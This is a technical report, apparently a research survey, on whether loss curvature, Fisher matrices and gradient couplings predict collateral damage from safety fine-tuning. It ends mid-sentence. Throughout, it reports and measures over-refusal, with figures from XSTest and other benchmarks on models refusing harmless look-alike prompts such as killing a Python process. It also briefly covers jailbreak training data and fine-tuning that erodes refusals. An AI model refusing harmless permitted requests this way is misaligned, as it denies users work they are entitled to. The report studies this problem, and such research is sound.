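# Does optimization geometry predict collateral damage from safety fine-tuning?

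## Safety fine-tuning, its side effects and how they are measured

Developers first train a language model on general text in a long stage that gives it knowledge and fluency, then adjust its behavior in shorter stages called fine-tuning. Safety fine-tuning aims to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. A well-known side effect is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request, usually one that looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". The prompt asks how to stop a running program, but after safety fine-tuning a model may refuse to answer because the wording resembles a request for help with killing something alive.

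Over-refusal is the best-known kind of off-target damage, an unwanted change in behaviour that the training was not meant to affect. Developers normally find such damage by testing the finished model. This report examines whether they could predict it from the geometry of the training. The candidate predictors are the curvature of the model's loss, the direction of the weight change (the model's parameters after fine-tuning minus those before) and the preconditioner, a matrix that some training algorithms use to rescale each step.

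### Refusal training and unlearning

The simplest form of safety fine-tuning is refusal training, which shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, took 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers from a public collection called Alpaca and mixed in between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, each with a safe reply that GPT-3.5-turbo had written. Most of those replies were refusals. Training on the mixture minimises the cross-entropy loss

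$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the request, $y$ for the target answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is low when the model finds every token of the target answer likely.

This recipe does nothing specific to keep the model answering the question about the Python process. The ordinary instructions preserve general behaviour only by example, and presumably few of them resemble harmful requests. When Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe with 1,000 refusal pairs, two of their three models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts, while rejection of harmless look-alikes passed 20%. Both rates rose as training went on, which they attribute to the similar gradients of the two kinds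 of prompt.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested whether any fine-tuning would have this effect. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse), each paired with a safe answer from the model itself. The success rate of attacks fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusal of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. The same amount of training on plain harmless prompts raised that refusal rate only to 32.4%, which suggests that fine-tuning in general caused some of the increase and the safety data caused most of it.

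Unlearning has a different target. It changes a trained model so that the model no longer produces chosen content, such as hazardous facts about viruses. *LACUNA* (2026) lists the usual criteria: the suppression should extend to paraphrased questions, other outputs should stay much as they were, and the whole procedure should cost less than retraining from scratch. The method needs two bodies of data. The forget set holds what the model should stop producing, and the retain set represents the behaviour that should survive. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, write the goal as

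$$\max_\theta \; L_F(\theta) \;-\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_R}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The term $L_F$ grows as the forget set becomes less likely. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalizes every change in the outputs on the retain set $D_R$ relative to the model with the original weights $\theta_0$. Other methods work on the model's internals. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as training the model to have random hidden states on forget data and unchanged ones on retain data.

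KL in the formula is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$. For example, say a model begins its answer to a request with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If training shifts this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.037 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one. If training shifts it to 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76 nats.

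Unlearning usually includes data on the behaviour to preserve in its loss, whereas refusal training mostly leaves that behaviour unstated. Computing a geometric quantity for over-refusal therefore requires first choosing prompts to represent the behaviour to preserve.

### Scoring the damage

The direct way to measure over-refusal is to count how often a model refuses harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 such prompts, written by hand, in ten types that range from homonyms ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") to questions about the private details of fictional characters. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by a small edit, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. These are used to identify models that comply with everything.

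Llama 2's largest chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. When Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the conversation, those figures dropped to 14% and 15.6%. The weights were identical in both tests, so no property of the weight change can explain the gap. A fair test of a geometric predictor therefore has to keep the system prompt fixed.

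In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that XSTest had become too easy, since Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of its safe prompts properly. To replace it, they had one model generate toxic requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then had three other models vote to remove those that still looked harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000. They added 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer anything.

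It is harder to tell where a refusal comes from in commercial systems. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026 and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They attribute the high rates of Anthropic's models more to the access path than to the weights, partly because 99.8% of those refusals fell under a single policy reason code. If they are right, the geometry of fine-tuning is irrelevant to many of the refusals that users of those systems see. Experiments on open-weight models are better evidence for this question because researchers can run those models without a provider's filters.

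General benchmarks test the rest of a model's abilities. MMLU pools roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and *ICCU* (2026) uses it to detect collateral damage after unlearning. MT-Bench has GPT-4 grade a model's written answers out of ten. Both are only coarse measures of collateral damage. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, the model with 2,000 added safety examples gave over-cautious answers to more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts tested, yet its accuracy on the reading test BoolQ fell only from 77.16 to 77.09.

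Unlearning can leave similar gaps in a model's abilities. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. When asked which pigment makes plants green, it answered chlorophyll, but after a preface that mentioned biosecurity, it answered the same question with "This is a saaaa". Its MMLU score fell from 56.4 to 29.4 when the researchers placed a hazardous-knowledge question before each MMLU question.

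A third kind of score compares a model's outputs with those of the original model. McKinney and colleagues generated completions to 30,000 Alpaca instructions with the original model, then computed the average KL divergence per token between the original and the unlearned model. This measure needs no answer key or grader, and it detects changes too small to flip an answer. But it doesn't distinguish better from worse, so it counts harmless changes in phrasing as well as real losses in quality. The average can also mislead, because slight changes to every answer can give the same value as large changes to a few.

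Lu and colleagues measure refusal more finely than a refusal rate does, by adding up the probability that a model assigns to a fixed list of refusal phrases. In the early and middle phases of refusal training, this total reached about 10% on ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, although general capability and response quality held up. A refusal rate based only on the model's most likely answer can miss this increase entirely.

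### Gradients, curvature and the Fisher matrix

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature, or how the slopes change as the weights move. A small step along one of the Hessian's eigenvectors changes the slope only in that direction, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature along it. Directions with large eigenvalues are called sharp, and those with small eigenvalues are called flat.

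The basic reason to think that geometry might predict damage is that two weight changes of equal size can have very unequal effects. Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $50a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2$. The Hessian has eigenvalue 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$. Starting from the minimum at zero, a step of 0.1 along $a$ raises the loss by 0.5, while a step of the same length along $b$ raises it by 0.005. A step along $b$ would have to be ten times as long to raise the loss by as much.

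The Fisher matrix applies the same idea to the model's outputs. For a chosen set of prompts it is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\big],$$

and for a small weight change $\delta$ the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs on those prompts is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} F \delta$. For the usual language-model loss it coincides with the Gauss-Newton matrix, the name that McKinney and colleagues use. If 100 and 1 in the toy example were eigenvalues of a Fisher matrix, a step of 0.01 along the sharp direction would move the output distribution by 0.005 nats, and the same step along the flat one by 0.00005.

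The matrix depends on the prompts used to compute it. If those prompts are all about recipes, the matrix shows which weight changes would disturb the model's answers about recipes, but it may barely reflect changes that would ruin its answers about chemistry.

### Off-target damage and safety erosion

Much of the research on geometry and safety concerns the reverse of over-refusal, called safety erosion here. Fine-tuning a model on a harmless task, such as school mathematics, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, from dialogue summaries to openly harmful examples, and every run made the model more harmful.

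The algebra of the Fisher matrix is the same for safety erosion and off-target damage, but the matrices differ because the behaviour to preserve differs. That behaviour is refusal of harmful prompts in the case of safety erosion, and everything else, or a chosen part of it such as responses to the look-alikes, in the case of off-target damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the safety Fisher matrix has its curvature concentrated in fewer directions than the matrix for general usefulness. It also reports that harmless fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the science test SciQ by about 10% but cut refusals far more sharply. A theory based on a few fragile refusal directions may therefore explain safety erosion but not damage to general abilities.

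The training data also differ in how closely they resemble the prompts where the damage appears. Fine-tuning on school mathematics weakens refusals of harmful requests, which have little in common with the training data. Over-refusal after safety fine-tuning affects prompts that closely resemble the training examples, and there the slope of the loss may matter more than its curvature.

### What counts as a prediction

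A claim that geometry "predicts" damage can have one of three strengths. The weakest is accounting, which uses a formula to show how a finished weight change produced damage that has already been measured. The next is ranking, in which researchers order several finished runs by damage from their weights alone, before anyone tests the models' behaviour. The strongest is forecasting, in which researchers must correctly predict the damage before training starts, using only the starting model, the data and the training settings.

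Researchers do not always distinguish predicting damage before fine-tuning from ranking models after it. Springer and colleagues compute an overlap score, which measures the weight change through the Fisher matrix of the model's safe behaviour, and they write that it requires only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But the formula takes the finished weight change as its input, so the score can only rank models that have already been trained. Such a ranking is useful where no good behavioural test exists. Over-refusal does have a good test, so the score would need to offer something that running the 250 prompts of XSTest does not.

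Weak training also complicates rankings because it does little damage. A model trained for only ten steps has weights that have barely moved, so it refuses few extra requests, harmful or harmless. Almost any measure of the size of the weight change will then correlate with the damage, because both grow as training proceeds. Finished models show a related pattern. Across the 32 that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. Damage therefore has to be compared at equal success on the intended task, because otherwise the comparison may only reflect differences in how strongly the models were trained.

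Two of the runs by Gupta and colleagues show how easily comparisons of side effects can mislead. Both mixed jailbreak attempts with harmless prompts of similar style, but one used the hardest jailbreak attempts available and the other used a random sample. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 30.0% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts when trained with the random sample, compared with 49.0% when trained with the hardest attempts. However, it also let through more attacks with the random sample, 7.9% compared with 5.1%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the lower refusal rate is due to weaker safety training.

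*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. After training on 1,024 safety examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 3% of harmful prompts, whether the training replies contained only a statement of refusal or only the reasons for refusing. It complied with 24% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on the statements and 71% when trained on the reasons. McKinney and colleagues offer a similar comparison for unlearning. Three methods lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.3% to about 30% and left MMLU scores within a point of one another, but their average KL divergence on ordinary instructions ranged from 0.029 to 0.067 nats per token. A geometric predictor ought to explain differences of this sort.

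Runs can be matched for success only if success is measured reliably. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, studied harmless fine-tuning and found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes through the data and fell later, so a run's safety result depended on when they measured it. Some of their models had learned to answer everything with a single letter, and an automatic safety judge marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. Scores near zero also make runs difficult to compare. On the smaller of their two models, Gupta and colleagues reduced attack success to 1.1% with the hardest prompts and 0.9% with a random draw, so it is hard to tell whether one run was stronger than the other. Matching runs properly requires harmful prompts that are hard enough for some of them still to get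 through.

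## The second-order bound on off-target damage

The argument that curvature should predict damage comes from research on continual learning, which studies networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Such networks often lose the ability to perform earlier tasks as they learn later ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Safety fine-tuning fits this description if we treat the behaviour it should preserve as the earlier task.

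### From the expansion to the bound

Let $L$ be the loss on the behaviour to preserve, $\theta_0$ the weights before fine-tuning and $\delta$ the weight change. A Taylor expansion around the starting weights gives

$$L(\theta_0+\delta) = L(\theta_0) + \nabla L(\theta_0)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + O(\|\delta\|^3),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$ at $\theta_0$. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the length of $\delta$, so it matters little if the change is short enough.

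Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, simplified this for two tasks. They assumed that training on the first task had ended at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and they dropped the remainder. The damage is then

$$L(\theta_0+\delta) - L(\theta_0) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

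The inequality holds because the loss has its greatest curvature along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same expansion to language models and write the damage as half the squared length of the change times the curvature in its direction, $\delta^{\top}H\delta/\|\delta\|^2$. The largest-eigenvalue bound uses the length of the change but not its actual direction, because it assumes the direction of greatest curvature.

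If we add a third weight with eigenvalue 0.01 to the earlier toy loss, whose Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1, the bound for a change of length 0.1 is 0.5 in every direction. The actual damage is 0.5 along the sharpest direction, but 0.005 and 0.00005 along the other two eigenvectors. For the flattest direction, the bound is therefore 10,000 times too high.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the bound on small networks trained to classify handwritten digits, and then the same digits rotated or with their pixels shuffled. They varied the learning rate, batch size and other settings, and found that forgetting correlated strongly with $\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2$. All the networks reached about 90% accuracy on the second task, so weak training on that task doesn't explain the result. But $\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2$ includes the squared length of $\delta$, so we can't tell from the correlation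 alone how much the curvature contributed.

In a more informative comparison, they used training settings meant to find flat minima on the first task, the second, both or neither. Average forgetting was 19.37 with neither, 12.45 with the second task alone and 4.77 with the first alone. Flatness at the point where training on the second task starts therefore seems to matter most. But the settings also tended to keep the weights closer to zero, which shortens the distance between the two solutions.

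### The Fisher version

Springer and colleagues avoid the assumption about the gradient by measuring damage as the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the new model's. This divergence is zero when $\delta = 0$ and can never be negative, so the starting weights are a minimum however badly the model was trained. The same fact follows from the algebra. The gradient of the divergence at the start is minus the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers, and that average equals the gradient of the total probability of all answers, which is always 1. The first-order term vanishes exactly, and the Hessian at that point is the Fisher matrix $F$:

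$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0+\delta}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F \delta + O(\|\delta\|^3).$$

A drawback of the KL divergence is that it measures any change, good or bad. Springer and colleagues want to measure how much less probability the new model gives to ideal answers, and they can equate that with the divergence only by assuming that the original model's output distribution was already ideal. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same match between the Hessian and the Fisher matrix at an optimum where the model's distribution equals its target. But Llama 2's largest chat model, for instance, was far from ideal on XSTest's safe prompts because it refused too many of them. Fine-tuning that fixed this would produce a large KL divergence, which the Fisher formula would count as damage.

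### The average over random directions

If nothing is known about the direction of the weight change, one can average over all of them. Springer and colleagues take $\delta = \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the length and $g$ is a unit vector drawn uniformly at random from the $n$ dimensions of the parameter space. By symmetry the average of $gg^{\top}$ is the identity matrix divided by $n$, so the average damage is

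$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\delta\big] = \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. The same formula holds with the Hessian in place of $F$. In the example above it gives 0.01 × 101.01 / 6, or about 0.17.

That average is high only because one direction in three is sharp. If we add completely flat directions until the model has a billion parameters, the average for a change of the same length falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the worst case stays at 0.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes loose in high dimensions, and they expect the trace to track forgetting better than the largest eigenvalue if the change is spread evenly over the eigenvectors. Springer and colleagues use the random average as a baseline for real fine-tuning, which damages safety far more often than random updates would.

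Some of the best evidence that overall curvature matters comes from experiments that change it deliberately. Watts and colleagues pretrained small language models with Sharpness-Aware Minimization, which trains a model to keep its loss low even after a small adverse shift in the weights. With small batches, this should roughly reduce the trace of the Hessian. They then fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code. Its loss on general text rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that learned the code equally well. In a one-billion-parameter model, using the same method late in pretraining cut forgetting after mathematics fine-tuning by 31%.

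These results support the general claim that flatter models forget less, but they don't show that $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ correctly predicts the amount of damage in a particular run. The pretraining method may also have changed other things besides the curvature.

### Whether the start is a minimum

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) drops the gradient term for language models, arguing that pretraining ends near a local minimum. This is reasonable for the loss on the pretraining text as a whole, but the behaviour to preserve in safety fine-tuning is often much narrower, such as helpful answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. The gradient can be zero on the whole corpus without being zero on each part, because the gradients of different parts can cancel. Safety training also usually follows other fine-tuning, which may have moved the model away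 from the pretraining minimum.

Even a modest slope can outweigh curvature when the change is short, because the slope's effect grows with the length of the change and the curvature's effect grows with the length squared. If the preserved loss has a slope of 1 along the earlier direction with eigenvalue 1, a step of 0.1 uphill adds 0.1 through the slope and 0.005 through the curvature. The slope contributes more until the step is 2 units long. A step of 0.1 downhill would improve the preserved behaviour, a possibility that the curvature formula leaves out.

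Springer and colleagues reply that their results don't require an ideal starting model, only that the damage be at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$, minus a cubic remainder, for every sufficiently short change $\delta$. But this weaker condition still rules out a slope in the loss at the starting model, because a very short step downhill would reduce the loss by more than the cubic remainder allows. It therefore doesn't help with over-refusal, where harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes have similar gradients, so we should expect a slope.

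### Whether the change is small

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the expansion "can be arbitrarily bad" for large changes. They defend it by citing work that suggests the loss of very large networks is almost convex in a reasonable neighbourhood of a minimum. *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2020) also treats the expansion's validity as an assumption, and notes that most methods of its kind share it.

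Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global continual learning*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They raised the learning rate, which moved the weights further, and compared methods that rely on information from the old solution with methods that do not. Orthogonal gradient descent, which does rely on it, keeps each update perpendicular to stored gradients from earlier tasks. They prove that this method causes no forgetting as long as the quadratic approximation holds. On rotated digits, however, its forgetting rose from 16 to 30 percentage points of accuracy as the learning rate went from 0.001 to 0.1. Forgetting with Synaptic Intelligence, which re-centres its quadratic approximation after each task, fell from 16 points to 11.

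The contrast is imperfect because simple replay of old examples, which uses no local approximation, also forgot more on the same task at larger learning rates, with forgetting rising from about 3 to 9 points. Larger learning rates evidently do some harm that doesn't come from the local approximation failing. Lanzillotta and colleagues add that far from a minimum, moving along a sharp eigenvector is on average no worse than moving in any other direction. If so, the original curvature spectrum is uninformative once the weights have changed enough.

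Su and Zhang (2026) ran a more recent test on language models in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* They used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix, and tracked individual facts that the model should retain. For each fact they measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. A linear model predicted the effect of small weight perturbations on these margins very accurately, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 across six language models with up to 14 billion parameters. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on this linear model all failed.

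Su and Zhang found that forgetting a single fact in Qwen3-0.6B, their smallest model, required a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one on which they had validated the linear model. They also prove a result that applies to quadratic approximations, which might be accurate for larger changes than linear ones. Two training processes can have the same derivatives, up to any chosen order, throughout a region and still differ by any amount in the probability of an event outside it. Measuring more derivatives at the starting weights cannot remove that uncertainty without an assumption about how the loss behaves elsewhere.

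They partly addressed this by measuring how the response to perturbations changes during a reference training run. A bound that included this change held in all 112 test conditions, while a simplified bound without it failed in 14. The method can forecast the result of repeating the run with the data in a different order, but it can't forecast the result of an untried recipe because it requires carrying out the fine-tuning once. It also depends on plain stochastic gradient descent. Under Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales each weight's step separately, the responses stopped being proportional to the perturbation after about ten steps.

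### Whose behaviour the curvature describes

The bound applies only to the data used to compute the curvature, and harmless questions about killing processes or shooting photographs make up a tiny part of general web text.

Including look-alike prompts in the data mixture gives only weak protection. If they make up a share $p$ of the sample, the full sample's Fisher matrix is a weighted sum that includes $p$ times the Fisher matrix of the look-alikes. None of the terms can be negative, so the predicted divergence on the look-alikes is at most the predicted average divergence divided by $p$. If $p$ is 1%, a predicted average of 0.01 nats allows a predicted divergence of 1 nat on every look-alike.

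Computing the matrix on the look-alikes themselves works only for side effects that somebody has thought of. Sample size also matters. Springer and colleagues estimated their Fisher matrix from 100 safe completions in BeaverTails, a public dataset. If each completion contributes one gradient, the estimated matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many the true matrix has. Directions that the sample misses then appear perfectly flat.

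### Whether the loss tracks the behaviour

Refusal is more like a switch than a smooth quantity, at least when a model always gives its most likely answer. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Sure" with probability 51% and "Sorry" with probability 49%. Swapping these probabilities turns compliance into refusal, at a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats. If another model's probability of "Sure" fell from 99% to 60%, it would still comply, but the divergence would be about 0.46 nats, more than 500 times as large. The prompts most at risk are those on which the model was already close to refusing. Su and Zhang's margins measure how close it was, which the eigenvalues do not, and this is one reason to track margins instead of an average loss.

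If the model samples its answers at random, the divergence limits how much its behavior can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.005 nats limits the change in the refusal rate to 5 percentage points. But the inequality uses the divergence of the entire response, which is the sum of the per-token values. McKinney and colleagues' least disruptive unlearning method produced 0.029 nats per token on ordinary instructions, or about 2.9 nats over a hundred-token answer. At that level, the inequality no longer limits the change in the refusal rate.

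If the quadratic approximation holds, a small Fisher estimate can rule out a large change in sampled behaviour. But a large estimate doesn't imply that refusals have changed, since the model may only have changed its phrasing.

### Rescaling the parameters

A different objection is that the Hessian's eigenvalues can be changed without changing the model's outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output the same but changes the Hessian. They proved that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can be made arbitrarily large this way. They were criticizing the idea that flat minima explain why networks perform well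 on new data, but the objection applies equally to predictions of damage.

Rescaling a network's weights can change the largest-eigenvalue bound even when the network still computes the same function. For example, suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, $a$ and $b$, an input of 1, and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. At $a = b = 1$, the loss is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. At $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. Raising $a$ by 10% increases the loss by 0.005 in both versions. The bound is 0.01 for the original version and about 50 for the rescaled one, where the change in $a$ is ten times as large. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have similar symmetries. In the standard design, doubling an attention head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves the outputs unchanged.

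In this example $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ equals 0.005 in both versions, because the rescaling's effects on the Hessian and the weight change cancel. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the full quadratic expression, at least for simple rescalings. Under a more complicated change of coordinates, Dinh and colleagues' derivation gives the Hessian an extra term that depends on the gradient and disappears only where the gradient is zero.

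The Fisher matrix never gains such a term. For a small change in the model, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$ approximates the same KL divergence in any coordinates, and the divergence itself doesn't depend on them. But the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue, trace and condition number still change under rescaling, as the Hessian's do. So does the average over random directions, because directions that are uniformly distributed in one set of coordinates are not uniform in another. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that multiplying all parameters by the same factor preserves the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, and proposes the shape of the spectrum as a more dependable measure. Scaling the layers by different factors, as Dinh and colleagues did, can still change that shape.

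Two papers have replied to the objection without defending curvature as a measure. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) accepts that curvature depends on the parametrization and favours the Bayesian evidence, a measure of how well the data support a model. Rescaling the parameters also requires rescaling the penalty that training places on large weights, and the two effects cancel in the evidence. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) criticises flatness but points out that rescaling also changes gradients, so the objection would count equally against training by gradient descent.

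The latter reply has some merit here. Fine-tuning takes place in one particular set of coordinates, and the same learning rate would move the two versions of the toy network differently. Eigenvalues in those coordinates can therefore help predict what training will do. But comparing the eigenvalues of two separately trained models can mislead, because part of the difference may come from how each happens to distribute scale among its layers.

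### The 2021 behavioural experiments

$\lambda_{\max}$ is the same for all runs that start from the same model and should preserve the same behaviour, so the bound can rank these runs only by the length of the weight change. Bell and Lawrence (2021), in *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, used this fact in an early test of the claim that the curvature of the first task determines forgetting.

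Bell and Lawrence trained two-layer networks to sort images of stripes by the spacing of the stripes. The first task was always the same, and the second was one of 30 random variations on it. Only 12 of the 30 caused forgetting, which they defined as a rise of more than 0.2 in the first task's loss. Final losses on the first task ranged from 0.063 to 1.891. Bell and Lawrence concluded that first-task curvature "can only partially explain forgetting".

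The experiment did not measure the curvature, which was assumed to be constant because the first task was. The result also doesn't count against the full quadratic formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which accounts for the different directions and distances that different second tasks push the weights. It does count against using the largest eigenvalue, or any other property of the starting point alone, as a sufficient predictor.

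Bell and Lawrence predicted forgetting better with a simpler quantity, the largest entry in the gradient of the new task's loss before any training on that task. Across 30 random pairs of tasks, it correlated with later forgetting at 0.87 for the stripes and 0.83 for handwritten digits. For a larger network that classified photographs, the correlation was 0.67. The largest entry in the old task's gradient did not correlate with forgetting. Because the measure requires no fine-tuning, it can be used to forecast forgetting, though a large initial gradient may simply indicate that the weights have far to move.

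In another of their experiments, forgetting depended on how the later tasks differed from the first. When later tasks tilted the stripes but kept the same dividing line between wide and narrow spacing, the loss on the first task rose only from 0.076 to 0.079. When later tasks kept the tilt but shifted the dividing line, it rose from 0.087 to 1.412. Forgetting was severe when similar images needed different answers. Over-refusal arises in a similar situation, because a request to kill a Python process looks like a request to kill a person but needs the opposite response.

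## Over-refusal as a first-order effect of shared gradients

The curvature bound assumes that the model's weights are at a minimum of the loss for the behaviour to be preserved, so a small weight change has no first-order effect on that loss. Refusal of harmless prompts doesn't fit this assumption, because nothing in earlier training drives the gradient of the model's preference between refusing and helping to zero.

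Suppose the model can open its reply to the prompt about the Python process with only "Sorry" or "Sure". A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. The log-probability of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure" equals the difference between their logits, so raising the "Sorry" logit by 0.1 raises this difference by 0.1. A small weight change that changes the difference between the two logits therefore shifts the model's preference in proportion to the size of the weight change, even if earlier training made "Sure" overwhelmingly likely.

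This is compatible with the KL divergence being at a minimum before training. If a response has two possible openings and the probability of refusal is $p$, changing the log-odds of refusal by $\Delta m$ produces a divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)(\Delta m)^2$. Because the divergence depends on the square of the shift, a shift that produces only a tiny divergence can still turn an answer into a refusal, as in the earlier 51% to 49% example.

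### The refusal margin

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, work with whole replies instead of opening words. For a harmless prompt $x$ with a helpful reply $y$ and a refusal $y'$, they define the refusal margin as

$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Let $g'$ be the gradient of the loss on the refusal, $-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x)$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the helpful reply. The gradient of the margin is then $g - g'$. Now take one training step on harmful prompts paired with refusals. If $\bar g$ is their average gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate, the weights change by $-\eta \bar g$, and the margin changes by

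$$\Delta m = \eta\big(\langle g', \bar g\rangle - \langle g, \bar g\rangle\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

Each inner product is a gradient coupling, which measures how much a step on the harmful prompts also trains the model toward a particular reply to the harmless prompt. The margin rises if the step reinforces the refusal more than the helpful reply. Curvature affects the margin only through the $\eta^2$ term.

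Suppose the couplings are 0.6 for the refusal and 0.2 for the helpful reply, and the learning rate is 0.01. One step raises the margin by 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.004. If the couplings stayed constant, 500 steps would raise the margin by 2 and multiply the odds of refusing rather than helping by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If those are the only two options, a model that began with a 15% chance of refusing would end with a 57% chance.

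Both couplings in this example are positive, so each step also makes the helpful reply more likely, taking probability from replies other than $y$ and $y'$. A developer who tracked only the loss on helpful replies would see it fall while the model became more likely to refuse.

### From couplings to the neural tangent kernel

A gradient coupling combines the similarity of the two prompts with what the training example teaches. For the first token of a reply we can separate them. If the model trains on a harmful prompt $x_h$ with target token $r$, the logits on the harmless prompt change by approximately

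$$\Delta z(x) \approx \eta\, K(x, x_h)\,\big(e_r - \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_h)\big), \qquad K(x,x_h) = \nabla_\theta z(x)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_h)^{\top}.$$

The vector $e_r$ has a one at the target token and zeros elsewhere, so the bracketed term is the model's error on the harmful prompt. The matrix $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which describes how correcting each logit on one prompt changes the logits on another.

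The last layer gives a simple case. It multiplies the final hidden state $h$, the vector that summarises the text so far, by a matrix of output weights. If only those output weights train, the kernel is the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states times the identity matrix. With "Sorry" as the target, the margin between "Sorry" and "Sure" on the harmless prompt changes by

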